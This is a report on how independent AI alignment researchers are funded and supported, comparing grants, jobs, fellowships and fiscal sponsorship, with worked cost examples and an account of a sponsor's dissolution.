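# Between Independent Alignment Research and a Job: Sponsors, Shared Offices, Affiliations, Collectives and Fellowships

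## What a job supplies and what an independent researcher goes without

Alignment research is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also includes human oversight in the aim, saying that AI should follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and remain under people's control. The field is broad, and the grants in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) include one for a Stanford project on making the training of AI models more predictable and one for economists at Yale and MIT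 who study rules and incentives for AI systems. Some alignment research needs a great deal of computing power, but a person with a notebook and a good grasp of mathematics can do some of it at home.

Many alignment researchers are employees of AI companies, universities or non-profit institutes. Others are independent researchers, who work full-time on grants or savings with no employer or supervisor. (OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced $7.5 million for the same British programme, uses "independent" to mean outside the leading AI companies, so a salaried professor counts.) Fiscal sponsorship, shared offices, affiliate positions, research collectives and fellowship cohorts fall between the two groups. Each is an intermediate structure, meaning an arrangement that gives an independent researcher some of what an employer supplies without a permanent job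 in a research organisation. Judging these structures requires knowing what an employer supplies and which parts of it an independent researcher misses.

### Living on grants

John Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things over the following year and won his first grant in late 2019. When he described the life about two years later, at 29, he expected to earn roughly $90,000 that year. He set his own agenda, published most of his work on the forum LessWrong, and spent about a day on each grant application, usually getting a decision within a month. He explained that the one-day figure is a little misleading, because by then the applicant should already have set out the strategy, and the reasons for it, in public posts. He described independent research as self-employment, in which the researcher alone has to work out what to do, what to put first and how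 the work could be useful to anyone.

Wentworth thinks alignment suits this way of working. Researchers do not yet agree on how to pose the central problems, and someone with no commitment to an organisation's agenda may find a better way to pose them. His own agenda concerns "natural abstraction", the idea that some summaries of the world fit it so well that very different minds would arrive at the same ones. His standard example is a gas, in which collisions between molecules soon wipe out nearly all information that could help predict its motion, apart from a few quantities such as its total energy. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) reports that after two years spent mostly on one mathematical tool, he and a collaborator moved their main effort to finding the next one, without yet knowing what it would look like. An employee would probably find it hard to get such an open-ended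 plan approved by a line manager.

*Job description* is a page that an independent alignment researcher in Japan wrote to clarify the role. It lists "nobody" under "Reports To", though it notes that funders, mentors and people who give feedback count in a sense. The duties include making sure that the money does not run out, and the entry requirements include being able to handle taxes, insurance, bookkeeping and financial stress. In a note from March 2020, the writer says they have quit the field. The essay *I'm leaving AI alignment* gives a budget of $5,000 a month, from which a researcher who was "essentially a freelancer" had to pay social insurance, cover days lost to accounts and taxes, and save for periods without income.

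The money comes mostly in small amounts. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund whose grantees included Wentworth, made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 on, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. The average grant was a little over $40,000. The fund announced its closure in 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also accepts applications from individuals and expects most grants to stay below $150,000. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors give jointly, also handles grants to individuals and expects to distribute about $20 million in its first round. These sums are modest for the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are partly estimates, puts the 2025 giving of the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, at $400 million, but that funder usually finds grantees through its own research rather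 than through applications.

### The parts of a job

A job provides at least six things: pay and legal status, a workplace, colleagues, management, feedback and accountability. An independent researcher has to find each of them separately or do without.

Pay is the easiest to compare, and independent researchers fare worse than the size of their grants suggests. Wagner (2022), in *Grantees*, asked how people on grants arrange their finances. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that in the United States, grant income had left him considerably worse off than a salary of the same amount. Self-employed Americans pay all of their payroll taxes, part of which an employer would otherwise cover. Byrnes also had to pay for his own health plan, disability insurance and retirement savings. Another reply noted that American employees can draw unemployment insurance when a job ends, while contractors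 generally cannot. However, a $50,000 salary may cost an employer $75,000 or more including taxes and benefits, so a funder could in principle pay a larger grant for the same total cost. Taxes also vary by country, and a grantee in Brazil found that research grants of this kind were exempt from income tax there.

People who know the system disagree about how secure grant funding is. Byrnes reasoned that someone who wins a grant one year has a good chance of winning another the next, because they will have more experience and better contacts. A commenter named Linch thought this too hopeful for beginners, because a funder may reasonably pay for a trial year even if the applicant has only a 20% chance of turning out to be excellent. Most such trials would then end without a renewal, even if nobody had made a mistake.

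It is harder to put a price on a workplace and colleagues. Colleagues pass on, often without meaning to, a sense of what others have already done and what work is needed next. In *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research*, Anaeli V. (2026) describes following the common advice to skip job applications and start on useful work, and finding it hard to learn which work was needed. The work was in AI governance and biosecurity, not alignment, but anyone working alone would recognize the difficulty.

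The remaining three functions are management, feedback and accountability. They are easy to confuse, but any of them can occur without the other two, and much of the argument over independent research depends on distinguishing them. Management is regular help from another person with planning, priorities and obstacles. Feedback is informed criticism of the content of the research. Accountability means having to report to someone who can act on the report, for example by withdrawing the researcher's funding or place. A good supervisor provides all three in the same weekly meeting, which is probably why people tend to speak of "supervision" or "structure" as if it were one thing.

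Wentworth gets only feedback from his readers. In a comment on his 2025 plan, one reader argued at length that a theory he treats as a foundation describes an idealised learner that in effect tries every possible setting of a neural network, whereas real training moves in small local steps and can learn only what those steps can reach. Another wrote that he builds general theory from too few examples and that his progress falls short of what his earlier statements implied. Both criticisms are detailed and informed, but neither reader helps him plan his month or can stop his funding.

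A grant renewal is an example of accountability alone. The funder reads what the researcher has done and decides whether to pay for another year. This gives the funder real power over the researcher's life, even if the funder has never discussed a priority or found a flaw in an argument. A hypothetical example of management alone is a coach who goes through a mathematician's plans every Monday but cannot follow the mathematics and has no say over the money.

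This report defines accountability more strictly than everyday use does. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Some advice on independent research*, tells independent researchers to create "accountability mechanisms" for themselves, such as deciding early to publish a post whatever the result. This may be good advice, but a promise to oneself is not accountability in the sense used here. *Retrospective 12 sic months since MIRI* describes what happened to one researcher's self-imposed deadline in the autumn after a contract with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the field, ended. The researcher planned to work out which kinds of alignment research were worth doing, with a hard stop at the end of September. The question was still open on that date, and nobody else was waiting for an answer. The researcher carried on for two more months without setting a new deadline, talking to fewer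 and fewer people and getting less and less done.

Independent researchers seldom get feedback without asking for it. In an academic discipline, peer review routinely provides some. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety has built its own channels for training, funding and publication, largely outside academia. Researchers in the field often publish their own work directly. Hobbhahn therefore advises writing two or three pages about a project before starting it and sending them to a more experienced person, who may not have time to read them.

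### Whether a job or a grant leaves more freedom

In exchange, the independent researcher gets flexibility, meaning the freedom to choose, change or drop a research question and to decide where, when and with whom to work. A person with no boss seems to have more of it than an employee.

In December 2019 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which then spent about 80% of its time on animal welfare, said the main disadvantage of a grant would be that it tied its holder to a topic and a deadline. The organisation had invited questions on an online forum, and the researcher was answering one about when a funder should pay it to employ a researcher and when the funder should pay the researcher directly. In the job, the researcher said, it was possible to start on a topic, find it less tractable than it looked, and then drop it, widen it or turn it into something different. This happened often,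 because the promising directions became clear only as the work went on.

There is a sound point in this, because an applicant for a project grant has to choose a research question when they know least about it. An employer who pays for a person's time rather than a particular project can let them change the question as they learn more.

The comment is weak evidence. The researcher added "at least that's how I imagine it", which suggests an outsider's view of grants. Rethink Priorities was also raising money in the same post, and the question was in effect whether donors should prefer it to individuals. Its staff did not all see the freedom the same way. A colleague in the same discussion acknowledged some loss of independence and said that the organisation set most of its agenda collectively, but thought the guidance more than made up for it. So the freedom was largely the freedom to abandon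 or reshape a topic within a shared agenda, which is worth having but is much less than Wentworth has.

A grant also doesn't have to bind researchers to their original plans. The first reply to the comment suggested that funders should write terms that let researchers make large changes, and some agreements already seem to allow considerable freedom. The grantee in Brazil, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, had a tax lawyer read the agreement. The lawyer concluded that the recipient should spend the money on the research but owed the funder no services in return. Researchers who want a renewal still have some reason to keep to their plans, since anyone who drops the promised project will have to explain why in the next application.

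Independent work can also give a researcher more choice about where to live. Byrnes wrote, in a comment on Hobbhahn's advice, that he had worked independently because he did not want to move to another city and few if any organisations that might have hired him took remote workers. An employee of a tolerant institute can be freer than a grantee to change topic but much less free to choose where to live, so it means little to say that an arrangement "preserves flexibility" without specifying which freedom it preserves.

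### The case for something in between

The five intermediate structures each supply a different combination of the things a job provides. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, the organisers promised successful applicants fiscal sponsorship through Hack Club Bank where necessary. A shared office gives researchers with different funders or employers desks in the same building. An affiliate is a researcher attached to an organisation for a limited term who keeps a personal research agenda. A research collective is a group that does research together under its own rules, and most of its members are not employees. In a fellowship cohort, selected people do funded research over the same few months, usually with experienced researchers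 as mentors who advise on the content of the work. MATS runs such cohorts, and 87 people applied to mentor its winter 2025 cohort, requesting 223 places for fellows in total.

Supporters of these arrangements rarely write their argument out in full. It needs four premises:

1. People who work alone lack management, feedback and accountability.
2. The lack makes their research worse.
3. An intermediate structure supplies what is missing.
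4. It costs less freedom than a job does.

Premise 1 plausibly describes what happens by default, but it is too broad. Wentworth has plenty of feedback, and anyone who hopes for a second grant has some accountability. Management is the function a grant and an internet connection are least likely to provide.

Hobbhahn's description of how an independent project usually goes supports premise 2. A funder approves a plausible proposal. The researcher makes some progress, hits obstacles, cuts the project down, finds the smaller version still too ambitious, and writes up an unfinished fragment as the money runs out. Hobbhahn, who had then done independent research for about a year alongside a doctorate, offers this as a guess, not a count of actual projects. Staff at Rethink Priorities made a similar point as employees. One was sure of getting good criticism from at least half a dozen colleagues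 and expected to do worse work without it. Experienced people in alignment disagree about whether this holds for their field.

Premise 3 has to be true of a particular structure and a particular function. For example, a charity can keep a researcher's accounts in order without being able to find mistakes in a proof. Hobbhahn thinks joining a programme is almost surely better than working alone if the researcher's interests overlap with the programme's. But his list of programmes includes training courses as well as research fellowships, and his judgement is little evidence about the value of office space or affiliations.

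Premise 4 can fail in small ways even when an arrangement works well. The researcher who lost the autumn after the MIRI contract later led two projects in SPAR, a part-time programme that matches mentors with less experienced researchers. SPAR required a three-month plan and a finished product by a deadline. During the first project, the researcher felt pressure to avoid changing direction in ways that would waste a mentee's work, and guessed that more freedom would have made the research slightly better. But the researcher thought the lost freedom was probably justified, because the programme had to be able to assess plans and protect mentees.

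If all four premises hold, an intermediate structure is better than working alone for the quality of research and better than a job for freedom, but not necessarily better than a job overall. How much these advantages are worth depends on why someone is independent. Hobbhahn describes an apparent paradox in which people who can build a good research agenda alone are often the ones institutions want to hire, while people who cannot tend to struggle alone. The exceptions include people whose agenda no organisation pursues, people who want to work part-time or live in a particular place, and people who lack a job because there are too few. Those in the last group may care little about the freedom described in premise 4. The following sections test the four premises, starting with the second, because the other arrangements have little to fix if solitary researchers already do good work.

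## Whether researchers do worse work alone

Many people in alignment believe that most researchers do worse work independently than they would in a university, a non-profit or a company. Hobbhahn's paradox seems to support this belief. People usually learn from mentors how to set an agenda and check their own results, either during a doctorate or on a company's research team. If institutions then hire most of the people who have these skills, most of those left working alone probably lack them.

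Even if this argument is right about who ends up working alone, it doesn't show that working alone makes anyone's research worse, which the second premise requires. A weak researcher might do equally weak work in an office full of colleagues.

The paradox also assumes that there are enough jobs, and Hobbhahn himself came to think there were far too few. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, which he wrote soon after founding the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, he guessed that two to twenty times as many people could do useful work as the field had places for. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method for the estimate, and as a founder he had an interest in arguing for new organisations. But he was hiring at the time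 and expected to turn away many candidates he thought good enough. If he was even roughly right, failing to get a job was weak evidence of how good a researcher was.

### How working alone could harm research

Working alone may itself make research worse. Hobbhahn thinks the typical solo project shrinks until the money runs out because every remedy, such as finding a critic or collaborator or setting deadlines, depends on the researcher's own initiative. Newcomers are often afraid to approach established people. A supervisor might urge a researcher to drop a failing project, but people deciding alone often do so too late. Even if the unfinished result earns some praise, Hobbhahn expects the researcher to feel dissatisfied and move on to other things.

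Daniel Eth discussed the risks of independent research in a payout report for the Long-Term Future Fund, in a passage quoted by a contributor to the forum page *Independent research*. Eth thought the largest risk for people who work independently for a long time is that their research loses touch with the field's actual concerns and ends up with negligible value. Another is a lack of feedback, both on particular projects and on the researcher's skills. Getting the first kind of feedback doesn't guarantee the second, since a reader may catch a mistake in one paper without learning that its author makes the same mistake every time. Eth recommended sharing more unfinished work. However, Eth was assessing a single grantee, saw no sign that she was losing touch with the field, and thought her research deserved more attention than it got.

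In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a programmer who uses the name rmoehn describes his failed four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. He ran experiments on interrupting AI systems as they learn, wrote software partly to persuade one organisation to hire him, improved a program for another that had turned him down, and drew up 23 possible research projects. Each job application took him up to a week. He later decided that he should have learned the basics of machine learning before chasing results and jobs, and that jumping between areas had made him start from scratch each time. When a commenter asked what would have helped, he described a patient mentor with time for a weekly video call, though he still didn't know how to find one.

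A good mentor might well have noticed Rmoehn's jumping around within a few months. But his account is weaker evidence about working alone than it looks. He had research funding for only nine months. He spent the first year as a research student at a university and much of the next two working part-time. His formal education had ended with a bachelor's degree in computer science, and he lived far from other alignment researchers. He might have struggled in a research job too. In hindsight he thought the mentor should have told him to study for a year or two before attempting any research, which suggests that he needed a teacher more than a manager.

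A commenter on Hobbhahn's advice had a similar experience. They tried to do something entirely original without knowing enough to tell what was new or which parts would be hard, then got discouraged and put off further work for a long time. They still thought the attempt had been valuable. Both researchers were beginners, so neither case shows what happens when an experienced researcher works alone.

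Some of the harm may come from the way funders pay independent researchers. One grantee said that funders want results from the last grant before they approve the next one. Results, applications and payments all take time, so a grantee can spend many months not knowing whether there will be a gap in income. This grantee coped by doing contract work on the side and treating grants as one source of income among several. Contract work takes time from research, and a longer grant would help with that more than a manager or a critic could.

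### The case for individuals and very small groups

One essayist urged donors to fund people instead of projects or organisations, arguing that people who are good at solving problems tend to be good at choosing them too. The essayist added that people in large organisations tend to make similar predictions and take similar approaches, so funding many separate individuals spreads the risk. In a forum discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that many people in alignment believe most researchers do worse work when they are independent.

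Another commenter disagreed, arguing that most of the best work comes from independent researchers and very small organisations. Many individuals never find traction, and organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire, but the commenter thought a large fraction of that output did more harm than good. The commenter said that people who get stuck on a hard research problem at a company drift into machine learning engineering and may end up doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful without making them safer. The commenter also said that people at universities start chasing academic prestige. Someone else knew a promising researcher who had joined a company and was now writing a document to persuade colleagues about which research mattered. That was better than capabilities work, but it was no longer the research that had seemed promising.

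These are one or two people's impressions, and the main claim combines two very different groups. The commenter gave Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center as examples of very small organisations, describing them as teams of three or four people. Someone on such a team has colleagues, probably a salary, and regular criticism from people who know the work. If most of the best research comes from groups like that, this is evidence against large organisations but very little evidence for working alone.

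*What just happened?* also supports the worry about companies. It describes how the boundary between alignment and capabilities research has gradually eroded, and attributes this partly to people's fear of publicly criticising the powerful. An independent researcher has no employer to offend, but one who hopes for a job or a grant may be just as careful about voicing criticism.

A shortage of grants could also push people into AI companies. In 2023 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that the fund's lack of money was leading more researchers to work at Anthropic. The manager knew of people interviewing for capabilities teams there because they wanted a job close to safety work with at least some job security, and those were the jobs available. A colleague agreed about the people the fund was then turning away, but expected that grants to train less experienced people would do more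 to advance capabilities.

If the manager was right, researchers who have a mediocre year alone would sometimes otherwise have spent a productive year making AI more powerful. Someone worried about that power might well prefer the mediocre year. The manager was defending the value of the fund's own grants and was guessing from acquaintances, but had also turned down an offer from Anthropic, so was at least not trying to justify taking a job there.

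Hobbhahn also worried that people might join capabilities teams for lack of alternatives, but he wanted new organisations to hire them. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he called independent research "a band-aid to a much bigger problem". Many people with families or established careers won't take the risk of working independently, including some at technology companies who would happily join a safety organisation. Grants to individuals therefore can't keep everyone out of capabilities work. Hobbhahn also thought that people were more productive in a team, and the people who run a shared office in London think so too.

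### Average, spread and choice of problem

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims, because "independent researchers do worse work" can mean at least three things. Their average result may be worse. Their results may vary more, with more failures and perhaps more great successes. Or they may work on different problems, which one side considers better and the other worse.

An invented example shows how much the first two claims can differ. Suppose 100 employees and 100 independent researchers each complete one project. A useful result is worth 1 point and a major result is worth 5.

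| Result | Points | Employees | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Useful | 1 | 87 | 22 |
| Major | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Average points per person | | 1.02 | 0.62 |

The independent researchers have a much lower average, and seven in ten of them produce nothing, but as a group they produce more than twice as many major results.

The averages depend on how many points a major result is worth. At 13 points the two groups are equal, and at 20 the independent researchers are ahead by 1.82 to 1.47. Someone who thinks a few breakthroughs will decide whether alignment succeeds can therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the same projects as someone who values steady progress. The sizes of the groups matter too. With ten times as many employees, employees would produce 30 major results and independent researchers still only eight. Most of the best work would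 then come from organisations, even though each independent researcher was more likely to produce some.

Real independent researchers may not resemble the right-hand column. Hobbhahn calls independent research "a very high-variance path" because it has so little structure and oversight. This explains the 70 failures well but not the eight major results, because removing a supervisor can easily add failures without adding any successes. Independence would improve the top results only if organisations were preventing some excellent work, perhaps by steering people away from strange questions.

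There is some evidence on this from science in general. Physics World reported on a study of how far papers break with earlier research rather than build on it. Papers by a single author were 72% more likely than those by teams of five to be among the most disruptive 5%. But teams of ten were 50% more likely than smaller teams to write high-impact papers, and a study of patents found that lone inventors were less likely to achieve breakthroughs. The findings on papers are about the number of authors, so a single author may have a permanent university post, with a head of department and colleagues nearby. An independent alignment researcher is in a quite different position.

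The spread matters for intermediate structures because help that prevents failures might also prevent some successes. Suppose a programme turned half of the 70 failures into useful results, but its deadlines also reduced five of the eight major results to merely useful ones. If major results were worth 5 points, the average would rise from 0.62 to 0.77. If they were worth 20, it would fall from 1.82 to 1.22. A programme that prevented as many failures without affecting the major results would raise the average on either scale. This is a good reason to ask how each kind of help affects a researcher's freedom to pursue an unpopular question.

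The choice of problem can reverse the result even without breakthroughs. If a third of the employees' 87 useful results did harm, and each counted as minus 1, the employees' average would fall from 1.02 to 0.44, below that of the independent researchers. The commenter who defended small groups believed roughly this about organisations, and Eth's worry about drift is a similar concern about individuals. Nobody can score the work without first deciding which problems matter, and alignment researchers disagree about that. A critic might see Wentworth's years on natural abstraction as a clear case of drift, while an admirer might say he was working on the right problem before other people noticed it.

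### Why a simple comparison would settle little

Hobbhahn, Eth and the forum commenters all argued from experience, and none of them counted results. A simple comparison of employed and independent researchers' results would be hard to interpret.

Independent researchers are hard to compare with employees, mainly because employers choose people partly for their past research. Employees would therefore probably have better records even if working alone did no harm. Many independent researchers are also beginners, while many of the employees they would be compared with have doctorates. Some people stop doing independent research, as Rmoehn did when his attempt failed and he left the field, and as Hobbhahn did when he went on to run an organisation. If successful people get jobs, those who are still independent will look worse than the whole group that tried it.

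It isn't clear who belongs in which group. The contributor who quoted Eth in *Independent research* was unsure whether independent research should include collaborative research or research that employees do outside their jobs. Hobbhahn did his first year of independent work alongside a doctorate, so he had an institution and perhaps a supervisor, but not for that work.

Output is no easier to define. Transformer reports that AI safety researchers often self-publish to keep pace with new AI models, so a count of journal articles would miss much of their work. Citation counts would favour people with well-connected colleagues. Eth noted that independent research tends to get less attention than other work of the same quality because no organisation naturally circulates it. Some grants also pay for people to learn, and Hobbhahn advises people to decide at the start whether they want to produce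 research or acquire skills. A count of papers would make a year of study look like a failure even if it led to a good job.

A better study would follow the same researchers as they moved between independent work and jobs, and have experts judge their work without knowing who employed them at the time. This would control for fixed differences in talent, but not for growing experience. A funder could learn more by randomly choosing which borderline applicants to offer a mentor or a manager as well as a grant. The two groups would be similar at the start, so a later difference in the quality of their research would be good evidence of the help's effect.

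## Fiscal sponsorship

A fiscal sponsor can put a researcher on a payroll, usually for a percentage of the money it administers. Mentors and managers can help a researcher think, but they can't provide a payroll. A handful of sponsors now specialise in AI safety, though most have nothing to do with AI. Those whose failures made the news in recent years served park volunteers, youth groups and artists.

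### How the money moves

Suppose a donor wants to give $100,000 to a mathematician who works on alignment at home. The mathematician isn't a charity, so an American donor can't deduct the gift from taxable income. With a sponsor, the money takes a longer route:

1. The mathematician and the charity sign an agreement about the purpose of the project and the rules for spending.
2. The donor gives the $100,000 to the charity, which has tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code.
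3. The charity records the gift as its own asset and sets it aside for the project.
4. The mathematician draws a salary or a grant and asks for expenses, and the charity pays if the payment fits the agreement and the law.

The charity must actually control the money. NYLPI's *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020), a guide by public-interest lawyers in New York, gives "discretion and control" as the key requirement for sponsors that make grants to projects. If the charity simply forwarded donations, donors would in effect be getting a tax deduction for a private gift. Northeastern University School of Law (2025) warns that a sponsor can lose its own tax exemption if it oversees a project too loosely and the project does something the law forbids.

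The lawyer Gregory Colvin sorted sponsorship agreements into six models. *The Models*, a summary from the third edition of his book on the subject, ranks them by the project's financial independence. The two most common are Model A and Model C. In Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which pays its bills, bears its liabilities and generally employs its paid staff. In Model C, the project is a separate legal entity, and the sponsor vets it before making grants to it, as Nonprofit Law Blog explains. American tax officials approved Model C only after lawyers had negotiated with them for years, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory.

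Under Model A, the sponsor pays the mathematician a salary and withholds tax from it, whereas under Model C the mathematician receives a grant and has to handle the accounts and taxes. NNFS, the American network of fiscal sponsors, considers Model A particularly valuable for projects with employees.

In Britain, fiscal sponsorship is called fiscal hosting and operates under different law. Colvin's models are categories of American tax law, and Britain has no section 501(c)(3). A British charity must spend its money on its own charitable purposes, and the host's contract must specify who employs the staff and who owns the money. In its *Response to the dissolution of Open Collective Foundation* (2024), The Social Change Nest, a British host, credited an American sponsor with inspiring the movement in Britain and Europe.

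### Why donors and researchers want a sponsor

Most donor-advised funds and many private foundations require recipients to be public charities. Many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let a donor take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. Manifund, a platform that lets experts distribute donors' money, points out that someone who wants to support an independent researcher from such an account would otherwise have to ask the researcher to find a sponsor.

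Charities can pay individuals directly, but doing so is a nuisance for them. Caleb Parikh, the head of the Long-Term Future Fund, described the problem when he explained the fund's closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Most of what the fund supported was well within what its host charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, could do. But a good share of the grants Parikh was most excited about were legally complex or risky for the charity's reputation, and his first example was grants to individuals. These complex or risky grants took up disproportionate time, and he began to limit himself to considering grants the charity could handle. He thought this tradeoff was reasonable for the charity, but he didn't want to keep making it himself.

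The closure doesn't show that grants to individuals are unworkable. Parikh had other reasons, including better uses for the managers' time and a belief that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about the field. Both of the fund's successors accept individuals. The managers planned to spend about three quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, on existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The remaining $0.9 million or so was to help start the Transformative AI Fund, which belongs to the same charity as the old fund. Parikh understood that the charity was working on ways to make grants to individuals easier.

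Some independent researchers get a sponsor along with their grant, without having to look for one. Lightcone Commons decides whether each individual applicant's work counts as charitable and, if it does, acts as sponsor. Applicants whose work doesn't qualify can still get money from participating funders that aren't limited to charitable grants. Lightcone Commons' organiser has found it close to impossible to send money to Russia or India. The platform normally charges 3% for itself and 2% for the people who evaluate applications, both on top of the grant, so the researcher receives the full amount. Manifund also handles the sponsorship when its experts make a grant, and it takes 5% of donations.

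### Sponsors in AI safety

Ashgro is the sponsor that most clearly wants people who work alone. The first example of a strong candidate in its *FAQs* is an independent technical AI safety researcher who has already received a grant. Ashgro generally uses Model A and hires the project's leader as an employee. It handles accounting, legal compliance and tax filings, and gives each leader an online page showing the project's remaining funds. It is an American charity but can work with projects in most countries. Its fee is typically 5% to 10% of revenue, depending on the project's size, complexity and number of employees.

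Rethink Priorities also sponsors outside projects. Its fee for new ones typically starts at 14%, and its service is much broader. According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, the team will run hiring rounds, plan events, manage budgets and write business plans. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects. Many of the 195 may have had no funding, so this isn't an acceptance rate, but places are evidently scarce. The 15 projects had spent $19.7 million and taken on 114 staff, an average of about $1.3 million and seven or eight people each. These are organisations, and two of them, Apollo Research and the forecasting group Epoch, have since become independent. Directors of sponsored projects praise the service warmly in testimonials that Rethink Priorities chose to publish. Epoch's director said it freed hundreds of hours, but largely by helping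 with hiring, which a researcher working alone doesn't do.

Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes a cheaper, more basic service for a few outside teams, with a fee of about 7% of what they spend. Convergence promises an answer within two weeks of a first call. Applicants need strong funding prospects and must expect to spend at least $100,000 a year. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was less than half that, and most of its grantees would have fallen well short.

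*Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists several more sponsors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative mainly supports research groups at universities. SparkWell hosts projects until they can become independent organisations. Players Philanthropy Fund is a general sponsor that has more than 600 projects and takes on new ones quickly. Beacon, a newer sponsor, offers researchers "bureaucracy shielding". Another version of the *Founder Toolkit* describes the AI Alignment Foundation as providing grants and sponsorship to independent researchers. One person with a grant can therefore find a sponsor, but the sponsors that offer the most mainly serve teams.

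### What a $100,000 grant leaves

At Ashgro's rates, the fee on a $100,000 grant is between $5,000 and $10,000. Payroll taxes also reduce the researcher's pay. Byrnes had to cover the employer's share himself, and sponsored researchers bear it too, because the sponsor pays it out of the grant.

The table is for an American researcher who takes the whole grant as pay, has no expenses or benefits, and would owe self-employment tax on a direct grant. Employer and employee each pay 7.65% of the salary in payroll tax, and a self-employed person pays 15.3% on 92.35% of earnings.

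| | Direct grant | Ashgro at 5% | Ashgro at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's fee | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Employer's payroll taxes | $0 | $6,751 | $6,396 |
| Salary or earnings | $100,000 | $88,249 | $83,604 |
| Researcher's own payroll taxes | $14,130 | $6,751 | $6,396 |
| Left before income tax | $85,870 | $81,498 | $77,208 |

The researcher ends up about $4,400 worse off at the lower fee and $8,700 worse off at the higher one, in return for having someone else do the paperwork. At $50 an hour, or roughly $100,000 a year, the fee would pay for 100 to 200 hours of the researcher's time, which is two and a half to five working weeks. One person with one grant and few expenses probably doesn't spend that long on accounts. An accountant could do the yearly tax return, leaving the researcher to keep the receipts.

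On these numbers, sponsorship isn't worth buying just to save time if the funder is willing to pay the researcher directly. But if the donor can pay only a charity, the researcher may have to choose between getting $90,000 or $95,000 through a sponsor and getting nothing. The researcher could found a charity instead, but it would need a board and would have to file yearly returns. The US tax authority's short application form is open only to charities that expect to receive $50,000 a year or less, so a $100,000 grant would normally require the long form. Ashgro, which earns its income from sponsorship, argues that founding a charity is often not worth it for a small or temporary project.

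### An employer without a supervisor

A fiscal sponsor holds the researcher accountable, but only for whether the spending is lawful and charitable. It can refuse a payment or, as a last resort, end the agreement. It does not check whether the research is sound.

Sponsors say openly that they leave the research to the project. Convergence Analysis lists what it handles and what the project handles, and the first item on the project's list is "The research". When Rethink Priorities invited new projects for 2024, it promised that founders would keep their decision-making authority while it provided operational support and "fiduciary oversight", which means looking after the money responsibly. The closest it comes to management is helping to set goals and review performance, and training managers. A project leader with staff might find that useful, but Rethink Priorities doesn't offer alignment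 researchers guidance on technical choices, such as which of two lemmas to try first.

Sponsorship therefore mostly fails to meet the third premise of the case for intermediate structures, that they supply what solitary researchers lack. It does much better on the fourth, that they restrict researchers' freedom only a little. A sponsor checks that a project fits its mission before accepting it, but afterwards the researcher can usually change the question if the work stays within the agreed charitable purpose and the funder doesn't object. A sponsored project can't support a candidate for office, and American tax law restricts how much it can do to influence legislation. These limits would hardly affect someone working on natural abstraction, but could matter a good deal to someone writing about an AI bill. Rethink Priorities also expects projects to follow its employment practices, including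 its rules on harassment and conflicts of interest.

A Model A researcher is legally an employee, with a payslip and an employer who has duties to them. But the researcher, rather than the employer, finds the money and decides what work to do, and pays the employer a percentage. The job lasts as long as the grants do. Landlords and banks may prefer a payslip to a grant letter, and an institution's name may reassure people outside the field, but the researcher still has nobody to discuss the work with.

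Legal employment matters most to someone who wants to move to another country. The main work visas in the United States and Britain require an employer to offer a real job, which a person living on a grant doesn't have. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had helped with 32 successful visa applications in the two countries for staff of its sponsored projects. It hasn't published the number of failed applications, and it warns that it can't guarantee success. The projects were mostly teams with defined jobs, so the figure doesn't show how an immigration official would view a one-person project whose only employee chooses the work and raises the money for their own salary. A researcher who gets a visa this way becomes more dependent on the sponsor, because their right to stay may depend on the job.

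Rethink Priorities also hires people abroad through an employer of record, a company that employs staff in its own country on behalf of an organisation with no legal presence there. This lets a researcher in Portugal, for example, receive a regular salary with local taxes and social insurance, but it doesn't give anyone the right to live in another country.

### When a sponsor fails or withdraws

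Under Model A the sponsor owns the project's money and employs its staff, so a researcher can lose their funding and job at once through no fault of their own. Open Collective Foundation, an American sponsor with more than 600 projects, announced in February 2024 that it would dissolve at the end of the year. Mike Strode (2024), the programme officer who had to break the news, explained in *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024* that demand during the pandemic had tripled the foundation's size before it had built the systems to cope. In a letter to the projects, which Li (2024) forwarded to the members of one of them in *Important update*, he added that the foundation couldn't afford to offer so many complex services while also paying fees to the company whose software it used. It had stopped taking new projects in late 2023, but several existing ones were still surprised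 by the closure.

The letter, dated 27 February, set three deadlines. Projects could receive donations until 15 March, have employees until 30 June, and spend or transfer money until 30 September. A researcher on the foundation's payroll who was expecting a grant instalment in April would have had 17 days to get the donor to pay early or find another charity to receive it, and their salary would have stopped four months after the letter. The money was charitable, so projects could not withdraw their balances. They could spend the money on their work and close, spend it and move to another sponsor, or transfer it to another charity.

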